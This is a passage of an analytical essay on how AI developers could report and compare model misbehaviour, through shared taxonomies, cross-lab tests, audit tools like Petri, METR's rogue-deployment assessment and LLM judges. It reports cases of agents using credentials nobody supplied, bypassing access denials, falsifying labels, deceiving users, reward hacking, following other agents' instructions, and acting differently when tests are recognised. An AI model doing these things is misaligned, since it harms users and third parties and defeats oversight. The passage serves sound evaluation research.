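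A shared taxonomy should therefore define its categories by observable conduct. "Reports running a test that it did not run" and "changes a correct answer after the user disagrees" are easier to apply than "deceives" and "sycophancy". Motive still matters, since a developer would respond differently to a mistake than to deliberate conduct, but it can have its own label, with values such as "stated in the model's reasoning", "suggested by an experiment" and "no evidence".

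In Apollo's labelling task, Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of ordinary runs. It falsified none in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. At the ordinary rate, there would have been about 34 cases. The experiment therefore shows that the falsifications weren't random slips occurring at a fixed rate, but not whether the explanation changed the model's aims or just made it more careful.

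### One credential, several names

One example from OpenAI's simulation of coding work is a good test case for a shared taxonomy. A user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model looked inside a running service's settings, found its bot's secret token, and used it to read Slack messages. The conversation contained no explicit permission to do this, and the monitor rated the behaviour severity 3.

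OpenAI now sorts such behaviour into 11 categories. It doesn't give the category for this example, but "credential searching" seems closest. Astra received more credential-searching flags than Sol but fewer flags overall. If OpenAI had put these cases in a category as broad as "overreach", readers might not have been able to see the increase.

Anthropic has described similar conduct in several ways. The notes on Mythos Preview list "restriction circumvention" and "unauthorized data transfer" as monitoring categories. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company on "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens", in a passage about overly agentic behaviour.

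A shared category might be "uses a credential that nobody supplied for the task". The table compares it with the developers' own categories, based on their names and brief descriptions.

| Developer's category | Does the Slack case fit? | How it relates to the shared category |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitor: credential searching | Probably | Overlaps, if it includes searches that never lead to use |
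| OpenAI's workplace tests: circumventing restrictions | Perhaps | Overlaps; an agent can get round a block without a credential |
| Anthropic's training review: using or looking for credentials it should not have | Yes | Broader |
| Anthropic's monitoring: restriction circumvention | Probably | Overlaps; a stray password may have no restriction on it |
| Anthropic's monitoring: unauthorised data transfer | Only if the messages went somewhere they should not have | Overlaps |

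A mapping table like this also shows which old figures readers can reuse. If a developer's category is identical to the shared one, readers can use its count unchanged. If it is broader, its count is an upper limit on the count for the shared category, and if it is narrower, a lower limit. If the two only partly overlap, as in most of the rows above, the count gives neither limit, and the developer would have to sort the original transcripts again.

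Some private categories may have no counterpart. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers "wet blanket" responses as well as sycophancy. Where a category has no counterpart, the mapping table should list it as "no equivalent" so that nobody assigns the finding to the closest category instead.

### Borderline cases, levels and versions

Rules for borderline cases have to be specific enough that someone who didn't write them can apply them. In another of OpenAI's severity 3 examples, Astra had to add fake users to a test workspace. When it was denied access through the normal route, the model opened an administrative connection and created the memberships directly in the database. Whether this belongs in the same category as the Slack case depends on whose access it used. One possible rule is that a credential counts as supplied only if the user or operator provided it for that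 task, even if the agent could reach it anyway.

A real incident would test that rule further. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes a hacking exercise in January 2026 that Anthropic had accidentally left connected to the internet. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's system, which it believed was part of the exercise, and used a password stored there to gain administrator access. A hacking exercise may call for using a stolen password, but only against the assigned target. The rule would need to specify that permission to attack one system doesn't extend to another. The model's mistaken belief would be recorded under motive and wouldn't change the category.

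The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives reasons for borderline decisions in its monitor of AI incidents, so readers who disagree can see which part of the reasoning to dispute. In its entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), it classified the news as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because harm was plausible but had not happened. It ruled out "complementary information" because the article was not mainly about responses to earlier incidents.

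Some findings belong in two categories. The Slack case, for example, involves both using a credential and reading messages without permission. A taxonomy can allow several labels per finding but count only the primary one in totals. Otherwise, a lab that labels its transcripts more thoroughly will appear to have a worse model.

Categories also need levels of detail. OpenAI ran workplace tests of Sol without the confirmation policy that users normally get. Sol had a bad outcome in 18.8% of cases overall, but the rate was 38.0% for unauthorised transactions and 0.8% for service disruption. A company deciding whether to let an agent make payments needs the figure for transactions. *Ethos*, a proposal on an online forum for a shared language of AI behaviour, uses nested codes such as ATTACK.RESOURCE.STEAL, which a reader could shorten to the first one or two words. The structure is useful, but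 "attack" and "steal" imply a judgement about the act.

Version numbers matter because lists of categories change. OpenAI increased its monitor's categories from 6 to 11, and a longer list may produce more flags for the same conduct. It avoided this problem when it compared Astra with Sol by using the same monitor for both. It also replaced the label "undermining evaluation validity" with "oversight gaming", which it uses when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI explained the change, but a program that matched categories by name would record the new label as a different problem.

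### Testing whether coders agree

Good definitions should lead different people to the same answer. To check this, two coders sort the same transcripts without seeing each other's decisions. The simplest measure is the share on which they agree, but some agreement happens by chance, especially when nearly every transcript is harmless. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

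κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this fictitious example, two coders look for unsupplied credentials in two sets of 100 transcripts.

| | Behaviour is common | Behaviour is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 1 |
| Only coder A says yes | 10 | 1 |
| Only coder B says yes | 10 | 1 |
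| Both say no | 40 | 97 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 98% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 96.08% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.49 |

In the first set, each coder says yes half the time. If they decided independently, they would both say yes in 25% of cases and both say no in another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the second set, each coder says yes only 2% of the time, so they would agree by chance on about 96% of transcripts. The coders agree more often than in the first set, but kappa is lower because they disagree about two of the three transcripts that either of them flagged.

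Kappa is unstable when a behaviour is rare. If coder B changed one answer in the second set from no to yes to agree with coder A, kappa would rise from 0.49 to about 0.80. Serious misbehaviour is usually this rare or rarer, so a trial of the categories should include many suspected cases, and its organisers should publish the four counts along with kappa.

The coders should also judge independently, which takes more than hiding their answers from each other. OpenAI and Anthropic both use their own models as judges. Two copies of one model might agree because they share a habit that isn't in the written rules, so a better trial would give the same transcripts and rules to people and models from different organisations.

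### Three existing schemes

The ISO/IEC standard, which has the word "taxonomy" in its title, classifies information about AI systems, not their behaviour. Its four main parts cover a system's context, the system itself, its models and its datasets. The headings range from labour practices and intended purposes to computing hardware and the origin of data, and none of them names a behaviour. One developer could mention the Slack case under "functional limitations" and another under "risk management", and neither heading would distinguish it from a case in which a model gives bad medical advice.

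ISO/IEC's scheme is better suited to organising the documents in which behavioural findings appear. It is modular, so a company that builds a product on someone else's model can refer to the model's documentation and add its own description of the product. It also allows for information that doesn't apply to every system or may be inappropriate to disclose. But organisations can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing each item, so two that follow the standard may publish different information.

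Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, propose a taxonomy for loss of control, a term with conflicting definitions. The EU's Code of Practice refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could cover an agent that cheats on a test. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires "no clear path to regaining control", which would exclude that case.

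To find out what writers usually mean, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then defined three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great harm and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

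Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure they took from a US government threshold for national-level events and adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. The scheme has two dimensions, severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but it uses the same damage estimate as a proxy for both, so in practice the scenarios differ along only one dimension.

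The Slack case is a deviation, and the break-in by Opus 4.6 almost certainly is too. Stix and colleagues also count as deviations a coding agent that deleted a production database and an OpenAI agent that bought something without asking. They argue that loss of control shouldn't include the kinds of events that are already happening. This may help officials set priorities, but it puts nearly everything in current system cards into a single category. The degrees also describe outcomes, so the same conduct could be classified differently depending on whether the stolen password opened a test server or a power grid.

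MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, comes closer to a working taxonomy of behaviour. Its AILuminate benchmark tests how chatbots respond to dangerous requests. The first full version, from December 2024, had twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. Labs that used the same categories and requests could publish comparable rates of unsafe answers for each hazard.

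But these categories describe the subject of a harmful exchange, so they fit much better when a model helps a user commit fraud than when an agent breaks a rule on its own initiative. The user in the Slack case asked for nothing dangerous. The closest hazard is probably privacy, because the agent read other people's messages, but that label would not record its use of the credential. A shared taxonomy could keep the hazard categories for the subject of a request and add a separate set for the model's conduct.

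### A taxonomy of decisions

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes a public taxonomy of the decisions developers make. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, would own it. Martino Lena argues that safety claims depend on judgements about what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that developers can present these judgements as purely technical.

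One example in Martino Lena's article is scoring refusals as successes in a capability test. Another is OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and to rely on the model's alignment as the main safeguard. A third concerns corporate discretion. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators.

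Under the proposal, the AI Office would list the points in a model's life at which developers must make such choices, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Developers could still decide as they liked, but they would record their decisions, and the principles behind them, under the points on this list. The AI Office could then see which choices most companies make and which companies are consistent outliers, and could question their reasons.

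The owner of a list of decisions can write most of it in advance, which is an advantage over a list of behaviours. Every developer has to decide how to score refusals and when to stop testing, but nobody can predict everything a new model will do. Decisions would be harder to compare, though, because Martino Lena wouldn't have the regulator set a standard for justifications. Two companies could use the same stock phrase about balancing risks and benefits and mean different things by it.

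A taxonomy of behaviours would help readers find out how often agents use credentials that nobody gave them, while a taxonomy of decisions would help them find out why OpenAI's headline figure starts at severity 3 and why its monitor now has 11 categories. Those decisions affect the published rates, so each unit of disclosure could link to the decisions behind it.

### Who should own the categories

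Developers know their models best and can revise a list of categories within weeks, but they also have the most to gain from categories that make their models look good. A company whose model often takes credentials could merge that behaviour with a much rarer one, or rename it just before a release. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had such a motive when it changed its categories, but readers shouldn't have to rely on a developer's good faith.

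A standards body would be more independent of any one company, and its decisions can apply widely. National standards bodies in 34 European countries had to adopt the ISO/IEC taxonomy by May 2026 and withdraw conflicting standards. But the process is slow for a list that may need a new entry after every major incident. The ISO/IEC taxonomy took 16 months to go from a draft in July 2024, through a final draft in May 2025, to the published standard in November 2025.

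A regulator could require developers to use its categories, but its priorities would influence the list. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, which Bertuzzi associates with humanity's long-term wellbeing and a focus on catastrophes. A rival tradition of AI ethics puts human rights first. Whichever group wrote the taxonomy might divide its own concerns into ten categories and put the other's into one. The list could also change with a new government.

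Academic researchers have less stake in the results and could run the trials with independent coders. But they can't make anyone adopt their categories, and someone has to maintain the taxonomy after the grant ends. *Ethos* asks readers what would persuade a leading lab to use its proposed system, which is a harder problem than inventing the codes.

Dividing the work is probably best. Researchers could draft the categories and test them on real transcripts. A small permanent body, with developers in a minority, could approve new versions several times a year. A regulator could then require companies to use a current version without writing the definitions itself. Developers would still sort their own findings, much as software suppliers assign CVE identifiers under shared rules, and outsiders could check a sample.

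### Behaviours that nobody has named

One objection to a fixed list is that it hides new behaviours, because a coder may force an unfamiliar one into the nearest category or leave it out. Communication between agents shows that this risk is real. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began developing tests of whether an agent seeks out other agents and follows their instructions when its user wants neither. In one test, an agent with a browsing task found a simulated message board containing improper instructions, such as requests for private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions.

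OpenAI had also noticed agents in Codex contacting other agents that worked for the same user, and it acknowledges that none of its new measurements capture this. Coders using an older list might have filed the behaviour under exceeding instructions, where nobody could have counted it separately.

Behaviour that fits no listed category usually goes under "other", with a compulsory description of what the model did. Developers should publish how many findings they put there. If the share rose from 2% to 15% between two models, the list would be out of date, whatever the other categories showed. When the taxonomy's owners added a new category, developers could search the "other" findings and old transcripts for earlier cases, so that the behaviour didn't appear to have started when the category was added.

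A harder problem is that developers may test only for what is on the list. They can't use a catch-all category to report behaviour that nobody looked for, so a taxonomy should govern how they report findings and not limit what they investigate. They would still need open-ended exploration, outside testers and incident reports. But OpenAI and Anthropic already use fixed categories in their monitoring, so the risk exists even without a shared taxonomy. If both used the same list, an outsider could at least notice when one company reported on a behaviour and the other left it blank.

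## Comparing models with the same tests and the same assessors

A shared taxonomy or a common unit of disclosure would require developers to change their reports. The alternative is to leave the reports alone and measure the models in a common way. Labs can test each other's models or use the same tool, one assessor can examine several companies, and statisticians can link different tests using models that have been run on more than one. Nobody has to agree on a format first, which suits people who want evidence before standards, such as the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra.

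### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) published its results on August 27, covering Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, so the results are a better guide to the models than to the products.

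The exercise supplied the figure that system cards usually lack, which is what one lab's procedure reports for another lab's model.

| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Obeying standing instructions when a user pushes against them | Claude models slightly ahead of o3, and further ahead of the rest |
| Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini ahead of the Claude models |
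| Answering factual questions without browsing | Claude models refused as often as 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more things up |
| Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

No model appeared seriously misaligned in Anthropic's half of the joint tests, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while the company's other three models more readily helped with misuse, such as making drugs.

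OpenAI warned that these were not exact "apples-to-apples" comparisons. To test how Claude handled conflicting instructions, OpenAI reused prompts that people had found by trying to break particular OpenAI models. Claude's lead on this test is weak evidence, because such a test favours models that weren't used to select the prompts. OpenAI's benchmark of cases that its older models had mishandled has the same bias. OpenAI also left out tests that involve a separate developer message, because the two companies structure such messages differently. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader.

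Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew the special access it had granted, in a dispute over terms of use that both companies said was unrelated to the tests, Techzine reported. Anthropic has since compared its own models with other companies' models in a section of its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. In its June card, it states that Mythos 5 behaves in a more aligned way than other developers' models. But in the September card, most figures for other companies' models come from those companies' own results or public leaderboards, so differences in reporting again affect the comparison.

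### Petri, a shared tool for testing behaviour

The April comparison used Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Petri works much like the automated audit in Anthropic's system cards, but anyone can run it on any language model. According to Anthropic, a researcher starts with a seed instruction, which describes a situation to explore in plain language. An auditor model then probes the model under study, called the target, and a judge model scores the transcripts and picks out the most worrying ones for people to read.

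Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compares models from several companies. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran 181 seeds on every target, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges from three companies scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, with about equal results. GPT models were the least likely to take drastic steps that nobody had asked for. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking such a step and then misdescribing it when questioned.

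Like the scores from Anthropic's own audit, these scores are useful mainly for comparing models. A model's average for deception depends on how many of the 181 seeds give it a reason to deceive, and that number is largely arbitrary. A score of 0.2 in one company's card therefore can't be compared with 0.1 in another's unless both used the same seeds.

Anthropic, which developed Petri, has used it for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026 so that no AI company would control the tool. Meridian Labs now maintains Petri with the Institute's red team. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* includes more than 170 built-in seeds and a consistent rubric for the judge.

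People using the same audit tool may still follow different procedures, because each user chooses the auditor, the judge and the material to give the auditor. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) measured how much that material matters. They used two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and collected about 20 transcripts for each auditor-target pair in each condition. One of the behaviours they tested was reward hacking, defined here as using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. A panel of three other models scored it from 1 to 10.

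When the auditor could use a real codebase, average scores for reward hacking fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of auditor and target and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. In the other two pairings, scores were near the minimum with or without the codebase. When the auditor instead received transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark, scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that rise also appeared when the auditor received only the benchmark's abstract, so the auditor apparently learned what to look for rather than anything about the target.

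If one company gave its auditor a codebase and another did not, a three-point gap between their cards could come entirely from that choice. But the size of the effect is uncertain. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions, and the boost from transcripts disappeared when they framed reward hacking differently. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger had also given auditors real codebases, system prompts and tool definitions in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), and saw no significant change in how often models hacked their rewards. The studies used different models and scenarios, which may explain why their results disagree but also means that nobody can publish a standard correction for using a codebase.

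*Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that repetitions of one scenario are hard to compare because, even with identical settings, the auditor makes up new files, replies and tool results in each run. Averaging over many runs helps. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes an experiment with small models, some with their safety behaviour removed. Petri's score for "concerning" behaviour separated these from the ordinary versions almost perfectly, and it was stable after ten reruns. But this was an easy case, and two flagship models from rival companies would probably differ by much less.

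A person can also notice problems that scores don't show. In an Anthropic experiment with three models that were deliberate saboteurs, an automated auditing agent exposed only one. A human auditor caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. Two models with the same average score may therefore differ in ways that are visible only in their transcripts.

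### METR's Frontier Risk Report

One assessor can also ask several companies the same questions, including some about matters they don't publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission.

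Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought. Each also answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report. METR assessed the companies over a fixed period, February 16 to March 16, instead of assessing one model at its release. This approach also covers models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

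METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. For motive, it relied mainly on real conduct. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes a chart that plots incidents by overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection). Both measures describe a single event rather than a rate, so incidents from different companies can share the chart. METR found that agents routinely overreached or deceived to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain lasting power.

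METR, which had unusually good access, put little weight on benchmarks of what models tend to do or on staged demonstrations of misalignment. It preferred evidence from incidents, even though such tests would be the easiest kind to standardise.

But the public report doesn't rank the companies, and METR made efforts "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety." The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. A company could also withdraw without a public announcement until it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out.

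METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this influenced the rules. The companies also give METR access and computing credits for its evaluations. Still, they had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response.

A ranking might have been misleading in any case. The incidents came from system cards, from private reports by the companies and from cheating on METR's own tasks. A company that monitors its agents closely and reports what it finds will contribute more incidents than one that doesn't, so a count by company would partly measure monitoring and disclosure. METR could probably compare the four companies better than anyone outside them, because it had asked all four the same questions. But it kept that comparison private and published a conclusion about the industry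 as a whole.

Since then, most of the assessments on METR's list of updates have each covered one company. They include pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report.

### Linking different tests statistically

If companies won't run the same tests, statisticians can sometimes work out how the tests relate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for capability with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, which is about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. Their equation predicts the score of a model m on a benchmark b:

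score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and is lower for a benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty.

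Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to a common scale. In this fictitious example, both benchmarks have a slope of 2, and only model c was tested on both.

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model a | 73% | Not taken |
| Model b | Not taken | 27% |
| Model c | 88% | 50% |

Model c scored 50% on Y, so its capability equals Y's difficulty. It scored 88% on X, so its capability is about one unit above X's difficulty. Y is therefore about one unit harder than X. Model a scored 73% on X, which places it half a unit above X, and model b scored 27% on Y, which places it half a unit below Y. These are the same point on the scale, so the two models are equally capable, although their published scores differ by 46 percentage points.

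Ho and colleagues had to estimate the slopes as well, so they needed far more overlap than this. They dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They also had to fix the scale's starting point and units, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions. They did this by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The research organisation Epoch AI, where three of the five researchers work, uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

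The predictions were fairly accurate, explaining 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors also showed patterns of specialisation that a single number does not capture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better.

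Linking does not remove differences in testing, either. Many of the scores came from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models. If one company always reported results from a better scaffold, the estimates of its models' ability would include the scaffold's effect.

Results on behaviour are harder to link than results on capability. A model that is better at mathematics is usually better at coding too, so a single score can summarise much of its capability. But behaviours can conflict. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, the Claude models made up fewer answers partly because they refused so many questions, and they were better than o3 at following standing instructions but worse at resisting jailbreaks. A single score for "alignment" would hide these differences.

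Companies also mostly run their behavioural tests on their own models, so too few models have results from both one company's deception test and another's to link the two. Petri comparisons and joint exercises could provide the missing results, but only for the models they include.

Rare behaviour also causes a statistical problem. Ho and colleagues fitted their equation by minimising the squared errors in the scores. That method barely distinguishes a model that deceives users in 0.1% of tasks from one that does so in 0.01%, although the first deceives ten times as often. Ho and colleagues had a similar problem with new, very hard benchmarks. Most models scored near zero, so the estimates of difficulty were uncertain and probably too high. Most scores on tests of serious misbehaviour would also be near zero, so linking those tests would require a method that deals with counts of rare events.

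### Models that recognise the test

All of these approaches assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Many capable models can tell when someone is testing them, and some adjust their behaviour. Comparisons would still be valid if every model did so to the same extent, but models differ. In the Petri 2.0 results, Anthropic found that Gemini 3 Pro voiced awareness of being tested more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but still much less often than recent Claude models.

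Differences in how often models recognise tests can reverse a ranking. In a fictitious example, two models never deceive users in tests they recognise. Model A would deceive users in 10% of real conversations and recognises 40% of tests, while model B would deceive them in 8% and recognises 10%. On the same test, model A deceives in 6% of cases and model B in 7.2%, so the more deceptive model gets the better score. Discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions a test wouldn't fully solve this, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

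Testers can try to make the scenarios more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sends the auditor's implausible messages back for revision. Together, these changes cut the rate of voiced awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Kissane and colleagues raised their measure of realism from 4.6% to 32.8% by using real deployment material. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes a later add-on that runs the target inside its actual coding software, with the same system prompt and tools as in production.

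Some clues can't be removed without changing the test. A scenario about leaking secrets, for example, has to give the model secrets to leak. The rewritten Petri scenarios also placed temptations later and made them less conspicuous. Some models then took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, probably because they didn't notice the opportunity. A lower score on the new version could mean that a model has improved or that it missed the opportunity, so results from different versions of Petri are not comparable unless someone runs the same model on both.

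### Known tests and unequal access

Developers can train models to pass a shared test. Petri's seeds are public, so a developer could use them, or generate similar ones, to train a model to behave well in those situations without changing how it behaves elsewhere. The auditor's improvisation offers some protection, because a model can't memorise a conversation that changes every time, but it also makes repeated runs harder to compare.

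Keeping part of a test secret is a stronger protection. SecureBio keeps one set of tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on it than on the rest. It also forbids companies to train on its evaluations and gives them only summary statistics, so that they can't target particular tasks. But outsiders can't inspect or repeat the secret part, so they have to trust whoever holds it.

Assessors also have different levels of access to the models they compare. In 2025, OpenAI had long experience of how its own models work, but it tested Claude through a public interface. In the Petri 2.0 comparison, Anthropic ran its own and OpenAI's models without extended thinking to elicit a wider range of behaviour, so those results may not hold for customers who leave it on. Slater and colleagues didn't use GPT-5.6 Sol as a target because they expected high costs and many refusals. There may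 end up being more evidence about models that are cheaper to test and less likely to refuse.

### Judges that disagree

Most of these tests use a model to score the transcripts. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compares judges that score responses from 1 to 5. On the same responses, Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average score of 4.06 and GPT-5.2 gave 3.43, although they largely agreed on which responses were better (correlation of 0.77).

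The Claude judge rated Claude models 0.34 points above the others. The gap was 0.39 with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 0.35 with Gemini 3 Pro, so the Claude judge didn't unusually favour its own family. All three judges might still be biased towards Claude's style, though the Claude judge's scores also correlated well with people's (0.84). The difference in strictness between judges is a larger problem for anyone comparing two system cards. If each company used its own model as the judge, identical answers could get scores 0.63 points apart, which is more than the gap any judge found between Claude models and the rest.

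A shared panel of judges avoids this, although it helps less if its members make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats the correlation between judges' errors as one component of reliability, along with biases such as a preference for longer answers. The three judges in the study by Slater and colleagues agreed only moderately on behaviour, with scores of 0.63 to 0.75 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

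Models used as judges may also decline to score some transcripts. Slater and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge and replaced it because it declined so often. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used two judges to rate the auditor's conduct. Claude Opus 5 declined 126 of 893 transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. Most of those Opus 5 declined concerned cyberattacks or weapons. When one judge declined, only the other's score counted, so the average for the most dangerous subjects depended more on how strict one judge was.

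*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) takes two useful precautions. It excludes judge models from the group it compares with the target, and it treats scores as an order without assuming that the steps between them are equal. A rise from 2 to 3 may be much more serious than a rise from 7 to 8, and an average doesn't show which one happened.

### Rules for assessors

Assessors' reports need rules of their own, since two assessors can differ as much as two developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers access to models, conflicts of interest, independence, transparent methods and sensitive information. SecureBio helped write it and has published an account of how it applies the standard, with some additions. Its rules on redaction are stricter than those of METR's pilot.

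| | SecureBio, applying AEF-1 | METR's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the public report | SecureBio; developers see it in advance | METR; companies saw a draft a week in advance |
| What a developer may remove | Confidential business information, but not to hide performance or unfavourable findings | Any non-public information about itself |
| What readers learn about redactions | Whether they materially affect the conclusions | Only those METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |

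METR had asked for much more confidential information than a test of one model requires, so it may have had to offer more generous terms. Under both approaches, readers have to rely on the assessor's judgement of what is material. AEF-1 also doesn't specify which tests to run, so two assessors could follow it and still publish results that readers can't compare.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, published guidance on running tests in July 2026. Its *Best Practice* distinguishes between producing a model's answers and scoring them. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings need to be the same only if the purpose requires it. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should adapt the prompt to each model, because a prompt that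 suits one may lower another's performance.

The same distinction is useful for behaviour. To learn how often models deceive ordinary users, a tester should give every model the same typical requests. To learn whether a determined person could make a model deceive, the tester should search for each model's weaknesses with equal effort. OpenAI's 2025 test of conflicting instructions fell between the two approaches, because OpenAI searched for weaknesses in its own models and used the results to test other companies' models as well.

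The guidance also asks evaluators to check judge models against human judgements on a representative sample, keep full logs, state which safeguards were active, and report any output stating that the model is or might be in a test. But it mainly covers capability tests. It explicitly excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, and it leaves most agent tests to other documents.

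*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), covers evaluations more generally and recommends confidence intervals for almost all of them. ISED also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and to withhold a large share of their test questions to keep them out of training data. It expects reporting templates to become more common, but warns that overly rigid ones could encourage developers to game them.

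## Why no shared standard has emerged

AI developers already have several standards to choose from. STREAM covers the reporting of chemistry and biology tests, ISO/IEC's taxonomy organises information about AI systems, and AEF-1 sets rules for outside assessors. Some developers have also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles for responsible AI development. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories.

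None of these is both common to the main developers and specific about behaviour. The main developers have signed the Dumfries House Principles, but a commitment to human-centred development doesn't specify how to count a model's lies. STREAM is specific enough, but it was written for capability tests in two sciences. Official frameworks have also been vague. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compared eight of them in 2024, including the EU AI Act and the OECD's AI principles. Documentation was a common feature, but most of the frameworks gave little detail about the content or form of each document.

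There are at least five possible explanations for the lack of a shared standard. The science may be too young, different developers may want different behaviour from their models, they may lose too much by being candid, some secrecy may be justified, and the law may require publication without specifying its form. These explanations are compatible, so the question is how much each one contributes.

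### A young science

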